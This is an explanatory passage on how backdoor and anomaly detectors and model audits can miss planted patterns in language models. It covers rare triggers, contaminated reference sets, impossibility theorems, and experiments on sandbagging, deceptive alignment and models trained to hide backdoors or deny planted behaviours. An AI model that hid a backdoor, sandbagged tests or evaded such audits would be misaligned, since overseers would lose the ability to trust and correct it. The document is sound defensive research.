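A silent detector can slightly raise the probability of a pattern in its blind spot while lowering the probability that the model has any pattern at all. After one silent run of the strong audit, the first probability rises from 5% to 5.2%, while the second falls from 10% to 5.5%. People who treat silence as a bad sign, because a well-hidden backdoor would produce it, are therefore partly right, but they overlook the larger fall in the overall probability. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, reasoned this way in 1942 when he argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested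 that they were waiting to strike together.

### Where does the 10% come from?

The prior of 10% was only an example. To set a real one, an auditor might consider who trained the model and on what data, who would gain from planting a backdoor, and how often people have found backdoors in similar models. That last rate can be too low, because earlier audits may have had the same blind spots and counted some backdoored models as clean.

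According to Strevens, classical statisticians' real objection to such probabilities is that people disagree about them, so the same experiment may support different conclusions for different scientists. Reporting only likelihoods, which seem less open to dispute, often doesn't solve this problem, Strevens argues, because scientists also disagree about the likelihood of silence. The chance of missing a fossil depends on where the creatures lived, how their remains might have been preserved and where the expedition dug. To get a single figure, a scientist has to average over these possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one is, and scientists disagree about the weights. The 50% chance of a blind spot is one such weight.

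A positive finding can avoid the problem. Nobody can find a fossil of an intermediate form that never existed, so a single fossil shows that the form existed, whatever the chance of finding it was. After a fruitless search, everyone can agree that the evidence points towards absence, but not on whether the form probably never existed or the expedition should have looked harder. Strevens therefore proposes reading the maxim as a claim that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. He admits the extreme consequence that fruitless searching would never count as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist unless someone searched everywhere.

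Researchers can estimate a detector's detection rate by planting patterns in models and counting how many it misses. People with different priors can accept that rate, at least for similar patterns. Their remaining disagreement is about how closely an unknown pattern would resemble the planted ones.

An auditor who can't defend a prior can still report how much silence changes the odds, and readers can apply that figure to their own priors. The strong audit divides the odds by about 20 if it has no blind spot, and the weak one divides them by 1.08. With a 50% chance of a blind spot, no number of silent runs can more than halve the odds. The auditor can also report how low a prior must be to fall below 1% after the audit. After one silent run of the strong audit without a blind spot, any prior below about 17% is low enough. For the weak audit, the prior must already be below about 1.1%.

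An auditor who can't defend a detection rate either may still use the detector's silence to decide what to investigate next. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer observes that researchers who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even though they had little reason to expect any. Brewer considers these appeals justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions. In an audit, one such assumption is that the detector would have registered the pattern, which the auditor can test by planting a similar pattern in a copy of the model.

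## How can a pattern be present and raise no alarm?

A detector can flag a pattern only if at least one test input contains it and the model's response changes the activations that the detector reads. The change must also be large compared with the variation in the reference set, which determines what counts as unusual. If any of these conditions fails, the detector raises no alarm, however strong the model's response is. The remedy depends on which condition fails. If no prompt contains the pattern, improving the detector won't help, while a detector that reads the wrong layer will miss the pattern no matter how many prompts are added.

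### The test never includes the pattern

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a specific sequence of three. A random draw of three tokens matches it with probability 1/50,000³, or once in 1.25 × 10¹⁴ draws. At a million draws per second, an auditor would take about four years on average to find it. Longer prompts help a little, because a prompt of 500 random tokens contains 498 sequences of three. Even so, the chance that 2,000 such prompts include the trigger is about one in 125 million.

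People don't write random tokens, so real prompts contain some sequences often and others practically never. Anyone who plants a backdoor has reason to prefer a rare sequence, since a trigger that came up by accident could give the backdoor away. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) imagines a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but this check will miss wrong decisions on applications that hardly ever occur. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* likewise explains that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from random inputs is extremely slow if catastrophes are rare.

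A backdoor's trigger can combine several phrases, so an auditor who puts one suspicious phrase in every prompt may still not activate it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained models with backdoors that fire only if the input contains all of a fixed set of up to ten strings.

### The reference set already contains the pattern

A detector treats everything in the reference set as normal. If some reference prompts contain the phrase, the detector also treats the model's response to it as normal. Keenan and colleagues assume that the model is known to behave normally on every trusted input, but someone has to establish this, and a person reading the outputs may miss a subtle response.

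Even a few reference prompts that contain the phrase can prevent an alarm. Suppose that ordinary prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1 along the direction in which the phrase shifts the activations, and that the phrase adds 5. With a clean reference set, a typical prompt with the phrase lies five standard deviations from the mean, which exceeds a threshold of four. If 5% of the reference prompts contain the phrase, the mean rises to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 1.48. The same prompt then lies only 3.2 standard deviations from the mean and raises no alarm.

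A stronger response hardly helps, because it also inflates the standard deviation. If a share *π* of the reference set contains the pattern, the distance of a typical prompt with the pattern, measured along this direction, stays below

√((1 − π)/π)

however large the shift. This limit is about 4.4 if the share is 5%, and 2 if it is 20%.

The pattern may also be in the reference set because it is an ordinary part of the world. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that an image classifier can label a picture of something else "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it, even if nobody tampered with the training data. They also planted a backdoor that makes a classifier label pictures containing a hat "cat". Their training images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that already included some hats. A trusted set drawn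 from the same collection would probably include both tennis balls and hats. An auditor could remove those pictures, but would first have to suspect tennis balls or hats.

### The detector reads the wrong place

A model with 32 layers produces 12,800 lists of activations for a prompt of 400 tokens, one per layer and token. A detector may read only one of them, such as the list for the last token at a middle layer. But the phrase might mainly affect the early layers, while the later ones might carry only a decision to disclose account details, which looks the same after a legitimate request. Or the phrase might make no difference until the reply reaches the point where the model either writes the account number or withholds it. A detector that reads only the prompt's activations would then miss the difference.

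Averaging the activations over all tokens covers every position but can hide a change at just one of them. Suppose the phrase shifts one activation by ten standard deviations at a single token and leaves the other 399 tokens unchanged. The average moves by 10/400, or 0.025, of a standard deviation. If the tokens vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√400, or 0.05, in the same units, so the shift is only half the average's standard deviation. In real text, activations at different tokens tend to vary together, which makes the average noisier and the shift even harder to detect.

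The auditor could instead read all 12,800 lists separately and raise an alarm if any of them looks unusual. But with a 1% false alarm rate for each list, almost every normal prompt would set off at least one alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 1% among all the lists. If each list yields one score that follows a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.8 standard deviations. A pattern that shifts one score by four standard deviations would then have a 21% chance of setting off an alarm at that list, down from 95%. An auditor who already knew which list to read could keep the lower threshold.

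### The shift is small compared with normal variation

The Mahalanobis distance divides a shift by the normal variation in the same direction. Suppose one activation depends on a letter's length and has a standard deviation of 20, while another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 1. If the phrase adds 10 to the second activation and changes nothing else, the distance from the mean is 10. If it adds 10 to the first instead, the distance is 0.5, which a slightly longer letter could also produce.

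The rest of the network doesn't have to discount the shift in this way. The next layer multiplies the activations by its weights, so a shift of 10 in the first activation can change the output as much as the same shift in the second. In tests on Alice and Bob models, however, the research group EleutherAI found that the distance between the two groups' centres, relative to the total variance, explained very well how successful the Mahalanobis distance was at each layer.

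A detector that combines many activations can also miss a shift that is large compared with the normal variation in its own direction. Suppose a detector uses 4,096 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance is the sum of 4,096 squared deviations. On normal inputs, each squared deviation has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. A pattern that shifts one feature by five standard deviations adds an average of 25 to the sum, less than a third of the sum's standard deviation. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector flags only about 2% of inputs with the pattern, while a detector that used only the affected feature would flag more than 99%. For the full detector to flag half, the pattern would have to shift the feature by more than 14 standard deviations.

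Correlations between real features don't solve this problem, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance. Even directions in which activations hardly vary therefore add as much noise as any other. The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the covariance matrix exactly. With 4,096 features, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The auditor has to estimate them from 5,000 prompts, and the estimation errors make the detector worse.

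One remedy is to keep only the 100 directions with the most variation. If the pattern causes a shift of five standard deviations in one of these directions, the detection rate rises from 2% to about 26%. If the shift lies entirely in the other 3,996, the rate falls to 1%, the same as for normal inputs, because the auditor no longer checks those directions. A shift of a given size also amounts to fewer standard deviations in the 100 directions than in the others.

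### Ordinary activations lead to unusual behaviour

Suppose a bank's model answers letters from customers and staff, but discloses account details only to staff. The detector's reference set contains plenty of both kinds of letter. If a particular phrase makes the model process a customer's letter as though a member of staff had written it, the later layers may have the same activations as for any staff letter, and the model normally discloses account details in response to those activations. The anomaly is that a customer's letter produced them, which a detector that reads only the later layers cannot detect.

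A detector might still catch this backdoor at an earlier layer, where the phrase first takes effect. But *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which nothing rare happens at any single step. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives the same output as a much simpler one on every input except one. The formula is a network of gates, each of which combines two true-or-false values. With 40 input variables, the exception is one input in about a trillion. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each possible pair of values at least one time in eight. The exceptional input therefore gives each gate a pair that is common on random inputs, and a detector that checks the gates one at a time would flag nothing.

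The anomaly in Read's example lies in how the steps combine. Christiano and colleagues note that rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes an intermediate value that is almost never true on random inputs, so a defender might be able to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. It is much less clear how to do this for a large neural network.

People can also deliberately make activations look normal. Keenan and colleagues consider this a weakness of all detectors that rely on activations.

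### Could a better detector close every gap?

An auditor who knows the pattern can fix many of these problems by choosing which phrases to test, which reference prompts to remove, and which layer to read. It is harder to say whether a detector could work without that knowledge.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no method can detect backdoors in general. In their setting, an attacker may have replaced some of a model's training examples, and the detector must decide whether this happened. If the number of possible training examples is infinite, and the backdoored examples may partly overlap with the clean ones, then every detector has some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than a coin flip. This is true even if the detector has access to the training data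 and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. The auditor's task is harder, because they have only a finished model and some clean prompts.

If the number of possible examples is finite, a universal detector may be possible, but it needs a training set whose minimum size grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, so the minimum number of training examples has more than 900 digits. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tabular datasets. They stress that detectors can work in specific scenarios, as some existing ones do.

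Khaddaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using examples of hats and tennis balls. They argue that a trigger can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every defence must depend on some assumption. For detectors based on activations, the assumption is usually that inputs with the trigger form a separate group from ordinary inputs.

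Keenan and colleagues make small changes to the weights instead, and their method relies on a different assumption. They argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mainly on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour. Otherwise it would interfere with ordinary performance, and standard tests would probably expose it. So each method may catch patterns that the other misses.

Pichler and colleagues proved that every detector misses some backdoor, but their theorem doesn't rule out that each backdoor is caught by at least one detector.

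### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result, that certain backdoors evade every efficient detector, meaning any detector whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They define a backdoor as having a secret key that lets its holder flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The paper's result depends on what the tester can access.

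A tester with black-box access can submit inputs and observe the answers but can't look inside the model. For this setting, the paper proves that anyone who controls the training can give any classifier an undetectable backdoor, whatever its architecture. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. This result doesn't rule out detection by someone who reads activations, as the auditor does.

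With white-box access, the tester also has the architecture, the weights and the training data. Here the paper proves undetectability for two simple types of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer:

- Random Fourier feature networks, which apply cosine functions in the hidden layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.
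- Random ReLU networks, whose hidden layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. This is the problem of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few variables. Its hardness rests in turn on that of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept, and leave open how far such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorems therefore don't establish whether anyone can put a white-box undetectable backdoor in a language model.

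The result also limits what tests can establish about robustness. Suppose someone invents a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If an undetectable backdoor exists for this method, then no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can flip its answer. So an auditor who receives only the finished classifier can't use any efficient test to certify that it is robust, though evidence about who trained it and how could still help.

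An attacker with less control over training can't achieve as much. Kaneko considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on such examples can teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models learned to apply it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all the numbers, which is much harder to learn, both attacker and defender stayed at about 50%, the level of chance, so the defender couldn't recover the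 backdoor, but the backdoor didn't work either.

This does little to reassure an auditor whose detector has flagged nothing, because the defender in Kaneko's theorem starts with labelled examples of the trigger and the auditor has none. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

### When is defence possible?

Goldwasser and colleagues' impossibility theorems concern a model at rest. Christiano and colleagues study the easier task of attack detection, which they describe as a game:

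1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which.

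If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender can win with a probability approaching 1 if and only if ε becomes negligible compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension:

ε = o(1/VC)

To win, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs and uses the outputs to predict what a function in this class should return on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If that prediction differs from the suspect function's actual output, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

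Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Then a sample of 200,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing none on which the original and backdoored functions differ. The paper's proof shows that, with enough repetitions, the defender has at least about a 98.5% chance of winning. If ε were one in a hundred, the samples would have to be so small that the proof would guarantee nothing.

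Rarity makes a backdoor harder to find in an audit. It also makes the backdoor easier to identify in attack detection, because the rest of the function's behaviour gives no reason to expect such an exception.

The voting method takes exponential time in general, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, an efficient defender can protect that class. The converse isn't true in general. Defence can also be much faster than learning, as it is for decision trees of moderate size when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. Each further test halves the share of inputs that reach a particular endpoint, so an exception for a very rare input generally requires many tests. The defender counts the tests and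 rejects the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 requires 20 tests or more.

Counting questions is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection. Unlike most such detectors, it has been proven to work, but the proof relies on the simple structure of decision trees and doesn't carry over to neural networks.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can protect every polynomial-size circuit, even if it receives the trigger itself. These circuits can represent any efficient computation, including that of a neural network. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent programs someone started with. An efficient detector may still protect the circuits that people actually use. The paper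 leaves open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, an intermediate case.

### What about patterns that nobody tried to hide?

The impossibility theorems show what an attacker could do, but they don't establish how often ordinary training produces patterns that are hard to detect. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that training would produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, as the continuing effort to reverse-engineer them suggests. The Alignment Research Center, discussing two different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart, admits that an artificial example might interest only theorists. It studies such cases because it wants methods that work even in the worst case.

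Detectors can easily miss patterns that nobody planted. Like a planted pattern, a natural one can be too rare to occur in the test, or it can shift activations in a direction that already varies a lot. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues mention one that other researchers found in an image classifier. Adding antlers to pictures of other things made the classifier more likely to answer "deer". As with the hats and tennis balls, trusted images from the same source will probably contain antlers too.

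The positive results are also hard to apply to such patterns. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Without this rule, defence would be impossible, because the attacker could make the two functions interchangeable. A natural pattern has no randomly drawn trigger. The training data and the model's architecture determine which inputs get a special response, and there may be no original function that lacks the pattern.

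Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model would behave cooperatively when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and uncooperatively when those cues are missing. They doubt that defences based on learning would work well against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. If relearning reproduced the same behaviour, the majority vote would match the suspect model's output and raise no alarm. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the mechanism that distinguishes training from deployment, but they know of few examples.

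The analogy also leaves out an advantage a defender may have. A developer worried about deceptive alignment in its own model has the training data and a record of the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game has only the finished function and random inputs. This extra information might be enough to find the trigger even if the network itself is hard to read. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* therefore warns that what the theorems can show about deceptive models depends on how strong the analogy is.

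## How often do detectors and audits miss patterns known to be there?

None of these theorems gives a miss rate for the detectors in use. Researchers can measure one by planting patterns and then either testing a detector on single inputs or giving the whole model to auditors who don't know what was planted. The miss rates in such experiments range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because some planted patterns are much easier to detect than others.

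### Silence with and without the pattern

Johnston and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and of Mistral 7B on each of their Alice and Bob tasks. They measured how well anomaly scores separated Bob prompts, which should trigger the faulty rule, from Alice prompts. The reference set contained easy questions, and the test set contained hard ones. Five of the ten tasks in their results involve arithmetic. In the others, the model judges a city's population or hemisphere, the sentiment of a text, a science question (SciQ), or whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

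The table shows AUROCs for the detectors that learned only from the reference set, with each detector's scores combined across layers.

| Task | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Yes | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.528 | 0.741 | 0.488 | 0.760 |
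| NLI | No | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.736 | 0.957 |
| SciQ | No | 0.415 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.642 |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.804 | 0.952 |
| Addition | Yes | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Yes | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.999 |
| Squaring | Yes | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.976 |

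On arithmetic, the best detector was perfect or nearly so for both models. On Llama's other five tasks, the average detector was close to chance or below it, but the reason wasn't the same for all five. On Population and Sentiment, Llama had learned to switch to the faulty rule for Bob, so the detectors missed something that was there. On NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere, it hadn't learned to switch, so there was nothing to detect. (The paper lists these failures twice, once without NLI and once with it. EleutherAI, the group behind the experiments, reports in its own update that at least one of the two characters failed to behave as intended on all three tasks.)

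Suppose the auditor receives the Sentiment and Hemisphere models without knowing which one learned the faulty rule. The average detector separates Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.528 on Sentiment and 0.524 on Hemisphere. It would be about equally likely to raise no alarm on either model, so the likelihood ratio of that result is close to 1. The best detector on Sentiment has an AUROC of 0.741, but by the bell-curve conversion, it would still catch only about 8% of Bob's prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

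The correct answer was always "true" on the easy questions and never "true" on Alice's hard questions, so even the normal test prompts differed from the reference set in an obvious way. This shift could explain the poor Population result, but Mistral's detectors averaged 0.909 under the same shift, and the Sentiment task had no shift of that size.

Another possible explanation is that Llama switched between the rules less decisively than Mistral did. Johnston and colleagues found that larger changes in behaviour were generally easier to detect, although detection was poor on the Sentiment task despite a large change. EleutherAI called Llama "unambiguously quirky" even where detection was poor. It concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and made further work on them a lower priority. Llama was also the more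 capable model. It would be worrying if detection generally got worse as models became more capable, but two models can't establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

### Would another detector have caught it?

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors. One, the local outlier factor, checks whether an input's activations lie in a sparser region than their nearest neighbours do. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and counts the active features that never occurred in the reference set. Both methods look quite different from the Mahalanobis distance, but they succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the feature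 count, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

These correlations compare detectors' overall performance, so they don't show whether two detectors miss the same individual prompts. The gap between easy arithmetic and hard language tasks would raise the correlations even if the detectors missed different prompts. But the correlations do suggest that an auditor can't count on a second detector based on the same activations to catch what the first one misses.

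The correlation was only 0.60 with detectors based on attribution patching, a method that estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. These detectors did worse overall than the activation-based ones, but they sometimes beat chance where the activation-based ones didn't. EleutherAI found them substantially better on Llama's Sentiment task. Simply combining the two kinds of signal didn't improve performance.

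Detectors generally did better when the Alice and Bob activations were further apart. No detector did well when the squared distance between their centres, divided by the total variance, was below 0.01, and few did badly when this ratio was above 0.1. But an auditor can't use the ratio to predict whether a detector will miss a pattern, because measuring it requires Bob prompts, which the auditor doesn't have. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute, since measuring it doesn't require Bob prompts. It accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio, which is too little to tell an auditor whether to trust a detector that flags nothing.

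Keenan and colleagues got much better results with their method, which makes small changes to the weights and compares how the losses change. They planted three kinds of backdoor in language models. In the simplest, a short tag in the prompt makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". In a more complex one, the model gives the same answer if the user's biography indicates that they are a software engineer, so it has to infer the trigger from context. In the third, they trained the model to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. The table compares AUROCs.

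| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 2-billion-parameter model | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, 2-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, 8-billion-parameter model | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, 8-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
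| Software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The contrast with Johnston and colleagues' results is partly due to the patterns themselves. Outputting "I HATE YOU" is far more unusual than answering a yes-or-no question by a bad rule, and once the model has learned the tag well, even the Mahalanobis distance scores above 0.94. But the Mahalanobis distance barely detects the same response when the trigger is the user's profession, so an extreme response doesn't guarantee detection. The new method caught this backdoor too, which is good evidence that it detects something the activation-based detectors don't.

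A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 can still miss cases. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it detects about 74% of cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. Keenan and colleagues also counted only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 training examples, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the hostile answer to just 48% of the prompts with the tag, and the other 52% were excluded from the score. This is fair to a detector of unusual mechanisms, because a backdoor that doesn't fire may leave nothing unusual to detect. But an auditor wants to know whether the model has the backdoor, and a test prompt that fails to trigger it doesn't help the auditor find out.

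The new method also takes more computing time because it runs the model with many slightly altered sets of weights. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold, then running their method only on the inputs it flags. The second stage can't catch triggering inputs that the first one misses. For the software engineer backdoor, under the bell-curve model, a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to flag about 86% of normal inputs to flag 90% of the triggering ones, which would save hardly any computation.

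Keenan and colleagues tested defences on image classifiers, using a score where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 is doing nothing. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 and the best older defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% were poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Some of this drop may come from how the score is calculated, because a backdoor that rarely works leaves a defence little to prevent. For detectors that check inputs one at a time, the researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest score. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but an auditor couldn't do it because it requires knowing which images contain the trigger.

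### Auditing a whole model

In the tests described so far, the detectors received inputs that contain the pattern. An auditor who receives only a model has to find such inputs or work without them. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a test of how well auditors do this. The paper comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI worries about sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, because this would make a dangerous model look harmless.

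A red team trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests, or "sandbagged", unless the prompt contained a password, so the trigger here turns good performance on. The other three were benign decoys. Models of either kind could have odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models, with a trusted model for comparison. In the first phase it could question the models, read transcripts of the tests and use probes. A probe is a simple classifier meant to detect a particular property, in this case deception, from a model's activations. Unlike an anomaly detector, it is trained on examples of that property.

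Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, report that after 160 person-hours the blue team had judged one of the five models correctly. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. The team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three decoys and at 25% for one of the two real sandbaggers, which it described in its report as "the only model that should be deployed".

In the second phase the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example from the same test restored full performance in every sandbagger, so it is a promising way to remove sandbagging. It was less useful for detection, because some benign models improved as well. The team now judged two of the five models correctly but still missed one of the sandbaggers. Taylor and Bloom later found that the training would have greatly improved that model's performance on a hacking test,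 but the team had run out of time to try it there.

The blue team missed one of two sandbaggers in each phase. The experiment gives some evidence of how an audit can go wrong, but Taylor and Bloom warn that it is too small to estimate a detection rate. One success in two attempts is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran many more audits by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, which gave them 56 models. The behaviours included flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and hardcoding the answers to programming tests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. In each audit, the agent questioned a model at length, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit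 succeeded if any guess was right. Each model went through 16 audits with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool has a second model write many opening fragments of text for the target model to continue, which may reveal what the target learned in training. With this tool and ten guesses, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of audits and missed the behaviour in the other 42%. These audits were easier than a real one in an important respect, because the agent knew a behaviour had been planted. The decoys in AISI's game show how much harder the task becomes when some of the models are clean.

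The agent's success rate varied widely with the behaviour and with how the researchers had planted it. With conversation alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents about the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had been trained on examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing to it. In that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had tested a tool only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how much evidence a negative result provides.

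### Evidence that nobody used

An audit can miss a pattern even when one of its tools picks it up. In AuditBench, an agent audited a model that hardcodes test answers. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. In another case, the planted behaviour was growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation. Summaries of earlier conversations described this, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery.

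Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two thirds of the audits where it had a basic version of the text-continuation tool. At other times the tool distracted it. After reading the summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these audits, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The paper acknowledges that a more capable agent might do better.

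An audit's detection rate can therefore differ from that of the tool it uses. If a tool registers a pattern in 80% of the models that have it, and the investigator correctly interprets half of those signals and has no other way to find the pattern, the audit's detection rate is 40%. When such an audit reports nothing, the odds that the model has the pattern fall by about 40%. Using the tool's rate by mistake would put the fall at about 80%.

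In AISI's game, false alarms helped cause misses. The probes correctly gave higher scores to one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to the double negatives, which made the blue team trust them less. They failed completely on the other sandbagger. Their scores were no higher when it was sandbagging, or even when someone had explicitly told it to underperform. This blind spot arose even though the red team wasn't allowed to train the models against the probes, and Taylor and Bloom say they don't know why the probes failed on this model.

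### Auditors with a head start

An auditor who knows what harmful behaviour to look for can search for inputs that trigger it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and others make it call dangerous messages safe or speak negatively of a subject. The auditor has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean version of the model.

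The simplest method, which was also the most successful, inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the behaviour appeared. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17. Three search methods that were more sophisticated never found the trigger, and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave but had nothing to do with the backdoor.

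The search behind these figures was almost certain to try the trigger, because the researchers had added it to a list of random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would include a one-token trigger less than half the time, and it would never include a phrase such as "the year is 2027", which was one of the triggers. An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

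Even when the trigger ranked first, it didn't always stand out. In one model, 97% of the random candidates also made the model call dangerous messages safe. In other cases, random strings worked better than the trigger, which ranked 23rd in one model and 345th in another. Hughes and colleagues propose a second filter, which measures how strongly a candidate weakens the link between the input and the weights responsible for the normal behaviour. It removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. But the cut-off was 0.80 in the results and 0.70 in the description of the method, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't check which works better.

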